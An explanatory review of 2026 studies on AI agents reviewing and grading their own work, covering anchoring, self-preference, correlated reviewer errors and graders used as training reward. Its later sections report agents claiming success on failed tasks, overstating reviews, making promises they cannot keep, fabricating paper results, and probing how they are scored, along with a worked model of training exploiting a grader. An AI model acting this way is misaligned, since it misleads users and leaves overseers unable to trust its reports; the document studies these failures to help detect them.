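In March 2026, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model finds more errors when it no longer sees the conversation that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. The experiment then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In one program that counts working days, for example, the planted error made it treat Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions:

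1. In the same session, with the whole conversation visible.
2. In the same session a second time, with the first review visible as well.
3. In a fresh session, with the original prompt and the finished work.
4. In a fresh session, with the finished work alone. This is the method that the paper calls Cross-Context Review.

In the results, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two.

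| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, prompt and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh session with the work alone did clearly better than the second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its leads over the fresh session with the prompt (p = 0.057) and over a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) could be chance.

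The paper's first version claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. Song later averaged the runs but excluded one same-session run, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. All three advantages would still be significant with that run included, so the conclusion depends on whether the doubtful run is counted.

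The closest test of anchoring here compares a single review in the same session with a review of the work alone, and the two differed by only 1.5 points. The second same-session review did much worse, but the first review was still visible to the reviewer. The worse result may therefore be due more to repeating the search for faults than to having written the work.

Hiding the prompt from a reviewer may reduce distraction, but it also makes some faults impossible to find. A reviewer that sees only a refund agent's proposed payment can't tell whether the customer asked about a different order.

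The experiment used one model and 30 pieces of work. Software matched the reported faults to the planted ones, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. A real fault that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Reviews from the fresh sessions were in English and same-session reviews were in Korean. The software looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed planted faults that the fresh sessions reported, though the model may also review better in English, which would have favoured those sessions.

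### When the patch is part of the conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of anchoring. A model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench task and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. It gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation that presented the patch without naming an author. The labels came from the project's tests.

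The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one. It was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose mainly for wrong patches. The same model rated the same kind of work each time, so a gap in its knowledge can't explain the drop.

The bias seems to require both the earlier conversation and the model's own writing in it. When the patch in the earlier turn came from another model, the score stayed at 0.99. In a related experiment with insecure patches, telling the model that it had written them typically moved average ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

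This effect is much clearer than the one in Song's experiment, possibly because a rating can change even when the reviewer notices the same faults. The Claude reviewers, similarly, sometimes described a defect and still accepted the patch. The wrong patches here failed the ordinary tests, while those in the Claude study had passed them and were probably harder to recognise, so the high scores don't mean that a fresh conversation makes review reliable. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test long agent runs, where the conversation contains much more than one patch.

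### Self-preference

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) compared coding sessions by agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model also judged which agent had done better on five measures, including the end result and how pleasant the agent was to work with. Both judges saw the same sessions, so a real difference in quality should have pushed both toward the same winner.

The judges chose different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons. In 29 of those 36, each judge preferred the agent from its own model family, and in the other 7, each preferred the agent from the other judge's family. Pleasantness accounted for 11 of the 29 and none of the 7. Without it, the split was 18 to 7, so the pattern is weaker on the more concrete measures. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias affected close decisions but not the overall winner.

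This is evidence that judges favor their own model family, but not that they do so because the work is theirs. Developers train their models toward a certain style, and a judge might rate that style just as highly in work from another source. There were also no human labels to show which judge was right when the judges disagreed.

The 2026 paper *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes another way to mistake poor judgement for self-preference. A model that answers a hard question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it. To account for this, the paper measures how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from a different but equally capable model, and counts only an additional preference for the judge's own wrong answers as self-preference.

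Hiding the author's name may do little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers, because they can still favour familiar content or wording. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the models' names reduced this effect by about 8%, although one would expect it to grow.

The evidence against self-preference comes from a task where a program can check what is correct. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke an explicit instruction, such as to write everything in capitals. For each draft, they found a small edit that the program confirmed had fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft then decided, in its original conversation, whether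 to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

Authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). If authors defended their own work, they should have rejected more than the other models.

However, the choice of comparison models could be hiding an effect. Rejection rates were 14–18% for all four groups of authors, but ranged from 9% to 44% across the models judging the same drafts. A strict outside reviewer makes an author look open to correction. The study also used older, mid-range models such as GPT-4o mini.

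When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always named a problem with it. In one case, the edit added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program checked only the explicit instructions, so some of these rejections may have been justified.

This test combined self-preference with anchoring, because the authors could still see their original conversation. Neither appeared to make them resist a correction. But they were given the repair, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found the fault themselves. The results are compatible with AgentLens's if self-preference matters more when the verdict depends on taste than when it depends on a rule.

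### Shared blind spots

The 2026 paper *The Specification as Quality Gate* makes the general argument for using an independent reviewer. It argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family share so much training that they tend to miss the same faults, so the reviewer catches few errors that the author hadn't already avoided.

But a model can sometimes catch its own faults when it reviews its work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical check had proved insecure, and recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The models were asked specifically about security, which probably helped. The experiment included no secure programs, so it couldn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

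Two reviewers can make many of the same errors. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches. If their errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 13. Similar training may explain the overlap, but some patches are hard for any reviewer, and some of the 21 may have been labelled wrong only because they failed an over-strict test.

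*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared reviewers from different developers on the same 30 pieces of work as before. Two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while a session of Claude Opus 4.6 and one of another model shared 37–46%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, and one Claude review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

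Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer for this work. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The kind of work also mattered. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than Claude on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%) but a lower one on code (29.8% against 40.7%), although Claude had written both the tutorials and the code. No significance tests are reported for these differences.

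Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of similar errors from the effect of frequent errors. If two reviewers accept wrong work at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

rate at which both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using small classifiers on each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a statement as true. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26 on average) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

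The formula shows why a different model family may help so little. Suppose two reviewers of refund drafts each accept 30% of the wrong ones. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer accepts only 25% of the wrong drafts, both accept 13.0%. A shop choosing a second reviewer therefore needs to measure how many wrong drafts each candidate accepts, and how many of those the first reviewer also accepts, because the model's family is a poor guide to either.

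## What happens when grades are used as reward or to select changes

Developers use grades to improve an agent's work in three ways. They can let the agent make several attempts and keep one that the grader accepts, which leaves the agent unchanged. They can train the model on graded runs so that it produces more runs like the ones that scored well. Or they can instead edit the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools and stored notes, and keep only the edits that raise the score.

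### Retrying until the grader accepts

Suppose the refund agent redrafts each request until a grader accepts the result. The grader has a recall of 0.90 and a false-pass rate of 0.05, and the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the share of accepted drafts that are right is:

0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

When the agent gets a request right 20% of the time, 82% of the drafts the grader accepts are right. When it gets a request right 1% of the time, only 15% are, because 99 of every 100 drafts are wrong and the grader accepts about five of those 99. False passes therefore matter most on the hardest requests. Lowering the false-pass rate to 0.01 would raise the two figures to 96% and 48%.

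Retrying also means that more of the harder requests end in an accepted draft. Suppose half the requests are easier and half are harder. With a single attempt, the grader accepts 22% of the easier requests and 6% of the harder ones, and 68% of the accepted drafts are right. With unlimited retries, every request ends in an accepted draft, and only 49% are right. The grader is equally good in both cases, but a single attempt leaves most of the harder requests unanswered.

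A limit of four attempts, after which staff take over, brings the figure back up to 65%. Easier requests need four or five attempts on average and harder ones about 17, so it is worth having a person check a draft that passed on the twentieth try.

### Training a model to correct itself

In the 2023 experiments, prompting models to review their own work often lowered their accuracy, and researchers tried training them to do it instead. The best-known early method is SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

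Kumar and colleagues found that training a model to imitate examples in which a right second answer follows a wrong first one gave small gains at best, for two reasons. The wrong answers in the examples came from the model before training, and the trained model made different mistakes, which it hadn't learned to fix. Models also tended to learn to give their best answer at once and then change almost nothing.

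SCoRe has the model produce both the first and second answers itself during training and compares them with known correct answers. In the first stage, the model earns reward for a right second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This stops the two attempts from becoming the same. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

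Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way and tested it on competition maths problems. The last two rows follow from their published totals.

| | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Correction rate (c) | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Corruption rate (γ) | 30.0% | 2.3% |

The trained model fixed somewhat more of its errors, but the larger change was that it almost stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. Revising lowered its score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 after, and the difference is the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points. On programming tasks, with an older Gemini model, revision added 3.0 points before training and 12.2 after. The model needed known answers only during training, so its review afterwards was still intrinsic.

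Later work moved much of the checking into the first answer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, places SCoRe alongside models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason from rewards. DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for correct final answers and came to recheck its steps before answering, without a separate review turn. In two other methods, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model also sets its own practice problems, and Absolute Zero checks the answers by running code.

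Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback, or a criterion that differs from the real objective, can steer such training in the wrong direction. The risk is small for maths problems with known answers but larger for work in a spreadsheet or a video editor, where a model judge may be the best grader a developer has.

### Training on runs that a judge accepted

*CUA-Universe* tests this kind of training for agents that combine mouse clicks with typed commands. The model Kimi K2.5 attempted many machine-written tasks in 16 desktop applications. A judge based on GPT-5.4 scored each run from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 0.75. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the 4,923 runs that remained.

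Going by the annotators' blind check of this judge, only about 1% of the training examples were flawed. Rejecting good runs removed some useful examples but didn't teach the model anything wrong. Given that the judge accepted roughly half of all runs, the annotators' counts imply a recall of about 95% and a false-pass rate of about 1%.

The cleanliness of the training data depended on how often Kimi K2.5 succeeded at the tasks, as well as on the judge's error rates. If the model had succeeded on only 1% of its attempts, about half the runs in the training set would have been wrong, even with the same error rates.

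On 160 new tasks, the trained model's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.58, slightly above the 0.52 of the model it had imitated. But the judge that selected the training runs also gave these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly. OSWorld's own checks are more independent. On 244 OSWorld tasks, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 40.2% with both clicks and commands, but only from 21.7% to 23.4% with clicks alone, so the model mainly learned to use commands well.

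Much of the gain also depended on practice with the programs OSWorld uses. When the researchers trained the model only on eight applications that OSWorld doesn't use, success rose by 3.2 points, or about eight tasks, which could be chance. None of the comparisons trains the model on unfiltered runs, so it is unknown how much the judge's filtering contributed.

### Runs that succeed by luck

A run can reach the right outcome for a bad reason, and an agent that learns from that run will repeat the bad reason. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, studied this in an agent that learns without training, by writing lessons from past attempts into a memory and reading the relevant ones before a new task.

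On WebArena, the set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the official grader accepted 7,937 recorded runs. A model judge read them and flagged 412 as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent had given no answer. For one task, the reference answer was "N/A". The agent looked at a list of projects, noted that it still had to check the user's contributions, and stopped without replying, which the grader accepted. An agent that stores this run in memory as a success may learn to give up early.

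Two people checked 200 of the accepted runs, 100 that the judge had flagged as lucky and 100 that it had called genuine. Six of the flagged runs were unclear, and the checkers confirmed 86 of the other 94. They also found 3 lucky runs among the 100 called genuine. The judge left more than 7,500 runs unflagged, so if 3% of those were lucky, it missed over 200 lucky successes.

Song and colleagues then replaced the judge with the official pass-or-fail labels and rebuilt the memory. Success fell on all five websites, and it fell most where the judge had flagged the largest share of accepted runs.

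| Website | Accepted runs flagged as lucky | Drop in success without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 14.0% | 8.5 points |
| Shopping | 5.8% | 3.5 points |
| GitLab | 4.9% | 3.5 points |
| Shopping admin | 2.4% | 1.8 points |
| Reddit | 2.0% | 1.8 points |

The match is striking, but it is based on only five websites. Removing the judge also removed its written diagnoses of failed runs, so lucky successes may not account for the whole drop.

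With the full method, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success on WebArena rose from 64.2% to 72.9%. The judge saw the reference answers on this benchmark. In one case, the model tried eight times to add two people to a GitLab project and succeeded once. With the lesson stored from those attempts, it went from no successes in eight attempts at four similar tasks to eight in eight. This learning is useful but narrow, since later WebArena tasks are often variants of earlier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the judge saw no labels, success rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

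The paper proposes that any self-improving agent should have to beat plain retrying. On four of the websites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts, and it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. With memory, its single attempts on the same sites succeeded 71.8% of the time on average. Memory therefore helped nearly as much as eight tries, without anyone having to pick the successful one. Using a grader with a 5% false-pass rate to pick it would yield less than the full 73.6%.

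Bad lessons also accumulate. On a sequence of coding tasks, two older memory methods helped the agent at first but eventually made it perform worse than it did with no memory. After 400 tasks, a version of Hippo that only added lessons solved 66% of 50 unseen tasks. The full version, which also replaces lessons that conflict with new evidence, solved 82%.

### Keeping or rejecting edits to an agent

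An edit to a prompt or a tool affects every later task, so it can repair known failures and break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the effect of an edit accordingly. ("Harness" is their word for the software around the model.) If Z is the share of tasks the current agent fails:

change in success = contribution from failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on the tasks that had succeeded

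Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 60% of requests, and an edit to the agent fixes failures that make up 5% of all requests. The edit raises the success rate only if the agent now fails on less than 8.3% of the requests it used to get right (0.05 / 0.60). Comparing two versions of an agent involves the same balance between correction and corruption as comparing two drafts.

A developer can only estimate an edit's gains and losses from a sample. Cai and colleagues therefore propose adopting an edit only when the estimated gain exceeds the possible losses plus the margins of error. Under their assumptions, this keeps the chance of adopting a harmful edit below a limit the developer sets.

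Their experiment shows the drawback of such caution. GPT-5.4 mini wrote edits to a program that solves data-science tasks in Python. It produced 96 outputs in each of three ways: working independently, revising after seeing how its solutions ran, and revising after also seeing which of them had passed. The researchers then tested each edit on 48 validation tasks. Separately, they ran the valid edits three times on 56 audit tasks that had not been used to write or choose them. An edit met the target if it contributed at least 5 points from failed tasks and changed success on the others by no more than 50 points on average.

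| How the model produced edits | Met the target on audit tasks | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 of 96 | 2 |
| Revising after seeing the runs | 25 of 96 | 0 |
| Revising after seeing runs and results | 33 of 96 | 0 |

Both adopted edits also met the target on the audit, as did 93 edits that were not adopted. One of those 93 raised the number of successful audit runs from 56 to 89 out of 168, and even the lower limit for its overall gain was 5.6 points. It had fixed 7 of the 48 validation tasks, or 14.6%, but 48 tasks were too few to prove that the edit was good, because the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8%, just short of the required 5%.

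The other 92 are weaker evidence of missed opportunities. Most met the target only by their point estimates, and some of those will have done so by chance. The target is also loose. In the group of tasks used for the successful example, the current agent had solved 17 of 56, so a drop of up to 50 points on those 17 could lower the overall score by 15 points, three times the required gain. Seeing pass-or-fail results didn't clearly help the model write better edits, since the uncertainty intervals for the three methods overlap widely.

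Validation takes more test runs as an agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score, so an agent ten times closer to perfect needs at least ten times as many.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) takes a more permissive approach. It builds on HyperAgents, a system in which one part of a program solves tasks and another part rewrites both parts. HyperAgents keeps every working version in an archive and tends to build on the ones with high scores. The paper adds a forecaster, a language model that predicts how a proposed edit will do on each task. If the predicted score is below that of the version being edited, the system revises the edit once before testing it.

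In each of five runs, the system produced 40 new versions and scored them on up to 60 coding tasks. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring version from each run on 166 held-out tasks. The starting agent solved 16.3% of those. The median gain was 13.25 percentage points (about 22 tasks) with the forecaster and 5.42 points (about 9 tasks) without it. The held-out tasks played no part in the selection, so these gains can't come from selecting lucky scores.

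The gains may owe less to forecasting than the comparison suggests. Complete runs with the forecaster used 3.4 times as many tokens on average, and the held-out test didn't equalise token use. The researchers did equalise it in a comparison on the development tasks, where the forecaster's advantage was 10.9%. A third system revised every edit once without any forecast. The forecaster led it by 4.4 points on a 100-point measure of progress, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3, so an extra round of revision might explain much of the benefit.

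A shop whose agent is already issuing refunds has reason to demand strong evidence for each edit, but a developer who is still searching for a good design can keep doubtful edits, as long as they use held-out cases to check whether the final version is any better.

### Agents that build the evaluation

For agents to improve themselves in a new field, somebody has to write a test. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could write it themselves. Each of nine agents had three hours and $200 to build an automatic test of at least 100 questions, covering coding, office work and reasoning. The test was meant to cheaply reproduce the scores that 14 established benchmarks give 13 models. The agents could try out questions on four of the models and see scores from six of the benchmarks. The rest stayed hidden until the tests were final.

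The best tests put about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and disagreements among the benchmarks limit any test to 91%. A simple baseline of 120 public questions, drawn at random from sources that people had chosen, reached 68%. Of the nine agent-built tests, one ran out of its testing budget and eight finished. Four of those eight ordered models better than the baseline when compared on the same models.

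How well a test did on the visible benchmarks was a poor guide to how well it did on the hidden ones. One measure rated how closely a test's scores matched the benchmarks' scores, with 100 for a perfect match. Claude Fable 5.1's test had the highest rating on the visible benchmarks, at 23, and Grok 4.7's had the highest on the hidden ones, at 26. Grok's test was best at putting models in the same order as the visible benchmarks, while Kimi K3's was best on the hidden ones. Each agent built only one test, so a repeat could change which tests came first, but none came close to reproducing the benchmarks' scores.

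Grok's test shows how fitting visible scores can go wrong. The agent searched for question weights that reproduced the known results, and ended up putting almost all the weight on six of its 20 office-work questions. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same answers but weighted every question equally, the coding and office-work scores matched the benchmarks considerably better.

Even 75% may be too optimistic for guiding self-improvement. The 13 models range from small open-weight ones to GPT-6 Astra, and many of the pairs are far apart in ability. Two versions of one agent that differ by a single edit are usually much closer, so a test that misorders a quarter of the model pairs would probably misorder a larger share of such versions.

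### How optimisation wears out a grader

A grader's error rates describe the runs that people labelled, and may not hold after training. Training on the grades changes the agent's runs, favouring whatever the grader accepts, including bad runs it accepts by mistake.

Suppose 40% of the refund agent's drafts are right, 58% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but end with a confident statement that the agent has checked everything. The grader passes 90% of the right drafts, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones, and all of the confident wrong ones. In each round of training, the agent learns to reproduce the exact mix of drafts the grader accepted.

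| Rounds of training | Grader's pass rate | True success rate | Share of wrong drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% | 8% |
| 1 | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 93% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 95% | 46% | nearly 100% |

At first, training works very well because it removes the ordinary errors. Then the confident wrong drafts gradually replace the right ones, since the grader accepts them slightly more often. The pass rate rises throughout. The grader hasn't changed, but its false-pass rate has gone from 8% to almost 100%. Real training is less exact and developers usually stop sooner, but because real improvement comes first and exploitation later, early success is a poor guide to whether to continue.

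The imaginary agent found the weakness by chance, but more capable agents may look for one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that year tried to find out how they were being scored.

Held-out cases alone don't reveal the problem. If the same grader scores them, it also passes wrong drafts that contain the confident statement, so the pass rate on new cases rises just as it did in training. The shop needs held-out labels, which are human verdicts on the current agent's drafts for those cases. Labels from before the training help little, because 200 of the original drafts would include only about four that were both confident and wrong.

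Comparing the two success rates may also reveal the problem late. After ten rounds, staff who label 200 new drafts would find about 175 right, and the grader would pass about 182. The warning sign is that the grader would pass all 25 wrong drafts, but it would also reject about 18 right ones, so the totals would stay close.

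## What recorded runs show about agents judging their own work

An agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through is judging its own work, even though nobody asked it for a review. Recorded runs make such judgements easy to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records of every session: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software logs the calls as they happen, so a researcher can compare what the agent said with what it did.

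### Claims of success on failed tasks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls a run a *false success* when the agent tells the user that the task is complete but the final state of the database or device shows that it isn't. The main data are 9,876 public runs, by agents built on eight models, from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 failed τ²-bench's check of the final state.

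Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for phrases from two lists. The first list signals completion, such as "successfully" and "has been processed". The second signals an admitted failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. A failed run counts as a false success if its message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

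| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

These figures are shares of failed runs, but a customer who hears only the agent's claim of success would rather know how often such claims are false. In the airline runs, agents falsely claimed success about 177 times and actually succeeded 1,404 times, so at least 11% of their success claims were false. The same calculation gives about 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

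The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can also check the state of the device, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. But telecom is the only domain of this kind, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways.

The rates also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

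One person labelled 200 of the failed runs, 100 from each of the two main categories, before seeing the phrase-based labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 91.5% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.86. This supports using the phrase lists for clear cases, but the sample left out the 361 ambiguous runs. If all of those were false successes, the overall false-success rate would be 56% instead of 36%.

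Matching phrases also doesn't show which action the agent claimed to have taken. For example, an agent that cancels the right order but refunds the wrong card has failed the task, even though its statement "your order has been cancelled" is true.

A second set of runs avoids the problem of wording because agents in AppWorld, a test built around personal apps, finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, and found that the agents had written "success" in 76% of them. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o.

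Model judges were poor at catching false successes on τ²-bench. Advani tried five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 83% on the same measure on new tasks. If staff checked the most suspicious tenth of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags would still be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

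### Promises nobody will keep

An agent can also mislead a customer about what it will do later. If the refund agent writes "I'll message you when the money arrives" but only runs when the customer writes first, it can't keep that promise. A database check at the end of the conversation won't detect this.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Unlike most of the evidence in this section, it is a controlled test of single replies with simulated tools. Four open-weight models of 8–14 billion parameters first answered without any tools or any information about when they would run. An automatic checker counted 45.9% of their replies as failures. In 37.2% the model promised something it couldn't do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it also served as the judge.

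Two people labelled 300 replies from across the experiment, with both labelling 100 of them. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.94) and fairly well with the checker (0.70). The checker was too strict, since people confirmed only 69% of the failures it reported. Reducing the reported failure rate of 45.9% accordingly gives 31.5%, which the researchers call a lower bound because it leaves out failures the checker missed. But the 69% is an average over set-ups with and without tools, so the bound holds only if the checker was at least that precise on replies without tools.

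Telling the models that they couldn't act between messages cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. When the models had a scheduling tool, a similar explanation made no difference, and they still made some promises without using the tool. Having the checker flag bad replies for rewriting removed nearly all the failures in the set-up without tools, but the same checker also scored the rewrites.

### Reports from real coding sessions

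Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions from developers' everyday work and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time while the overall rate of objections fell, so it may have grown mainly because other problems became rarer. The count leaves out any false report that the developer believed.

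Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that gap by drawing sessions at random, whether or not anyone had complained. They checked 435 work reports against the logs, and 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. This category is broader than false success, because it includes reports that correctly describe a finished job but get a number wrong. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them independently. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection in which Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses whose model is known, so the 37% figure may not hold for other developers' agents.

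The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing substantial real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Sorting out such a problem typically took three more messages from the user.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, found 60% of the unsupported claims when the researchers gave it the log and simply asked it to look for them, and 79% of its flags were right. It found 87%, with 91% of its flags right, when they gave it a list of the common kinds of misreporting and told it to compare each claim with the log. Some of this improvement may have come from using the same categories that had shaped the researchers' own view of what counts as unfaithful.

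Agents can overstate how much they reviewed, just as they can overstate other work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review five collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

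These rates depend heavily on the task. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small repositories and one-line instructions, and most of its 14 agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut in 12 runs. Agents may report accurately on short jobs but much less accurately on long, tedious ones.

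Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. So a shop could reasonably accept "I couldn't send the refund" but still check "I sent the refund" against the database.

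Even an accurate report can leave out what a reviewer needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posed questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record could recover 93% of the answers, while those with only the agent's reports could recover 52%. The agents answered 94% correctly when asked, so they had the information but had left it out of their reports.

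### Research agents that score themselves

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents each write 39 computer science papers, from the first idea to the final manuscript. After each stage, the agent scored its own work and revised it if the score was too low, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of revision rounds that raised the score, followed by the average change in score.

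| Agent | Ideas | Experiments | Manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 100%, +2.1 | 88%, +2.2 | 43%, 0.0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 35%, +0.4 | 78%, +2.0 | 64%, +1.5 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 100%, +3.0 | 91%, +2.2 | 61%, +1.6 |

The paper describes self-refinement as effective for ideas and experiments. But these scores could rise without any improvement in the work. Suppose an agent's scores are noisy, so that it is equally likely to give the same draft a 5 or a 7, and it revises only after a 5. If the revisions change nothing, half of them will still raise the score and none will lower it, for an average change of +1. An agent may also fix the faults it listed but miss those it can't detect, so its next score goes up although the main problem remains.

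Kimi Code's papers give good reason to doubt its scores for its own work. It raised its score in 91% of the rounds in which it revised experiments, but 77% of its finished papers had results or settings that didn't match the code and output files. In one paper, the program generated the reported results by adding random variation to numbers written in advance. The mismatch rate was 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Outside reviewers scored only the finished papers, so there is no independent measure of what each revision changed.

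The three agents also reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the files behind each paper. The rows below show which reviewer gave each average score, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

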